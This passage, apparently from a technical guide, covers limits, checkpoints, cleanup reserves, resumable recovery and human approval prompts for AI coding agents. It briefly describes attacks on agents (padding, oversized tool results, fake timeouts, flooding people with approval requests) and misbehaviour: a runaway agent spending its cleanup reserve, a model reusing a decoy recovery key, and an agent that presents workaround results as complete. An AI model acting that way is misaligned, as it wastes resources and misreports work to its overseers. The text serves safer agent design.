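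Stopping the subagent by hand is more final, because Claude Code then refuses any message the parent sends to resume it and reports that the subagent was cancelled. The user can still resume it, after which the parent can do so again. For unattended runs, a budget that covers the whole session is safer than a turn limit. A developer could also cap resumes with a pre-tool hook on `SendMessage`, the tool the parent uses to resume subagents.

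### A refactor stopped after 30 of 50 files

Suppose an agent has to rename a function from `getUser` to `fetchUser`. One file defines the function and 49 others call it. The agent changes the definition first, then the callers, but a limit ends the run after it has edited 30 of the 50 files. The other 20 still call `getUser`, which no longer exists, so the project no longer works.

Restoring all the files from Git would fix the project but throw away 30 correct edits. Finishing the other 20 would need a higher limit. A third option is to add a line that makes `getUser` a second name for `fetchUser`, so that both the edited and unedited files work.

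The agent would do better to add that line at the start and remove the old name only after changing every caller. It could then stop between any two files without breaking the project. Some work is harder to divide this way, such as changing a database format that every part of the program has to read.

A checkpoint is a saved state that someone can return to. If the agent runs the tests and commits its work after every ten files, a stop after 34 files can lose the edits to at most four of them. Claude Code can also give a subagent its own Git worktree, a separate working copy of the project, which keeps unfinished edits away from the developer's files.

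Returning to a checkpoint can destroy work. The command `git reset --hard` discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files, including any the developer made in the same working copy. Claude Code's auto mode therefore gives the reviewing model the repository's current status before it decides whether to allow such a command.

### Keeping a reserve for cleaning up

An agent that uses its entire allowance on the task has none left to get the project working again. In the example, suppose the agent makes ten tool calls to explore the project and two per file, one to read it and one to edit it. After 30 files, it has made 70 calls. If the limit is 80, the agent program can stop ordinary work at 70 and keep the last ten for adding the second name, running the tests, committing the result and writing a summary.

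The input for those ten calls would cost about 40 cents at the cached prices used earlier. If the agent first waited an hour for a person, the cache would have expired and the same input would cost about $1.10. A 50-cent reserve would then run out before the agent finished the cleanup.

The program should allow only cleanup tools at this stage, or a runaway agent will spend the reserve continuing what it was doing. An agent that has been stuck in a loop may also clean up badly. A fixed script can commit the files to a separate branch and list what changed without a model call, so it works even when no money is left.

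The person who takes over needs a short summary, such as this one:

```
Stopped by: workflow limit, 70 of 80 tool calls used, 10 kept for cleanup
Done: 30 of 50 files use fetchUser
Not done: 20 files in src/billing and src/reports use getUser
Current state: both names work and all tests pass
Next step: change the 20 files, then remove getUser
```

The agent program can fill in the call count, Git the list of changed files, and the test program the test result. The model only needs to write the parts that require judgment, such as the next step. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, applies a similar standard when an essential tool fails. An agent passes if it reports the failure and labels what it couldn't verify, and fails if it uses a workaround and presents the result as complete.

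### Resuming without repeating an action

The last call before a stop may have worked even if the agent received an error. Suppose the agent asks GitHub to open a pull request and the connection times out. If the agent tries again after resuming, it may open a second pull request, but if it doesn't, there may be none.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the action took effect before retrying it. In this case, the program would look for an open pull request from the agent's branch.

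Some services also accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. The agent program should store and reuse this key itself, because models can choose the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described neutrally, but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

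### Bounded Autonomy, a tested recovery system

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues combined limits with a way to resume stopped work. Every model and tool call goes through one gateway that the agent can't bypass. The operator divides each task into subtasks in advance, and each subtask gets a single token budget based on normal runs. Retrying or renaming a subtask doesn't give it another budget.

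The gateway reserves tokens before each model call and checks for identical calls, repeated errors and periods when the underlying records, such as a customer's order, don't change. If a subtask uses up its budget or stops making progress, the gateway freezes it.

A frozen subtask can continue only by using a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the run's tokens. All subtasks share the pool, nothing refills it, and a run gets at most three recovery attempts. Before each attempt, the program checks which actions took effect. It then gives the model a new context built from confirmed facts, leaving out suspect material.

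The test used 127 tasks, mostly in customer service. The comparison agent had the same subtasks but none of the budgets, gateway checks or recovery. With Qwen3.8-Flash and no attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks, and their token use differed by 0.2%. The table shows average tokens per task under the heaviest version of each attack, and the protected agent's success rate across all versions.

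| Attack | Tokens, unprotected | Tokens, protected | Saving | Success with recovery | Success without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 58% | 21% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | 211,000 | 76.9% | 64% | 23% |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 55% | 31% |

Recovery made a large difference. With limits but no recovery, the agent completed less than a third of its tasks under each attack. A system that stops runs and cannot resume them may therefore save tokens mainly by leaving tasks unfinished.

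Even with recovery, protection sometimes reduced the number of tasks completed. Under the heaviest padding attack, the protected agent completed 43% of tasks and the unprotected one 57%. Protection lowered total token use, but because fewer tasks were completed, tokens per completed task were about the same, at roughly 495,000 with protection and 482,000 without.

The 5.1% saving on false errors is weak evidence about the savings possible in endless loops. Four errors raised the unprotected agent's token use by only 22%, so there wasn't much to save.

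The design may also be harder to use for coding than for customer service, where a program can check whether an order has changed and the operator can list the steps of a refund in advance. With an unexplained bug, the subtasks are often unclear until someone finds the cause, and progress is as hard to check as it is with the staged budgets described earlier.

### When every stop asks a person

Pausing for a person's approval works less well the more often it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

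Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic uses these results to promote auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

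Developers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

An "always continue" button on a limit would soon remove it. A safer button allows a fixed amount more, such as 20 calls or $2, before the program asks again. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, so the program shouldn't raise a limit just because someone has pressed "continue" ten times.

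Asking a person for approval less often helps, provided the remaining questions are the important ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. If 20 subagents reach their limits together, one question about the whole job is better than 20 separate ones. Approval prompts also need their own rate limit, because an attacker can flood a person with requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports simulations in which flooding always worked without such a limit and about half the time with one.

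When an agent reaches a limit and asks whether to continue, it should give the person enough detail to decide. For example, "The agent has run the same failing test 30 times and spent $6" is much more informative than "Continue?" Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people push back more on broader questions. The person should also be able to reject an approach, not just a single action. Otherwise, a developer who refuses one new software library may get a request for a similar one a minute later.

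Pausing to ask a person doesn't help if nobody is there to answer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in unattended runs with permission prompts turned off, Claude Code denies the few calls that would still need a person. The model is then refused instead of paused, and it can keep trying. For an overnight run, the operator should decide beforehand how long to wait for an answer and have the program save the work and end the run when that time is up.
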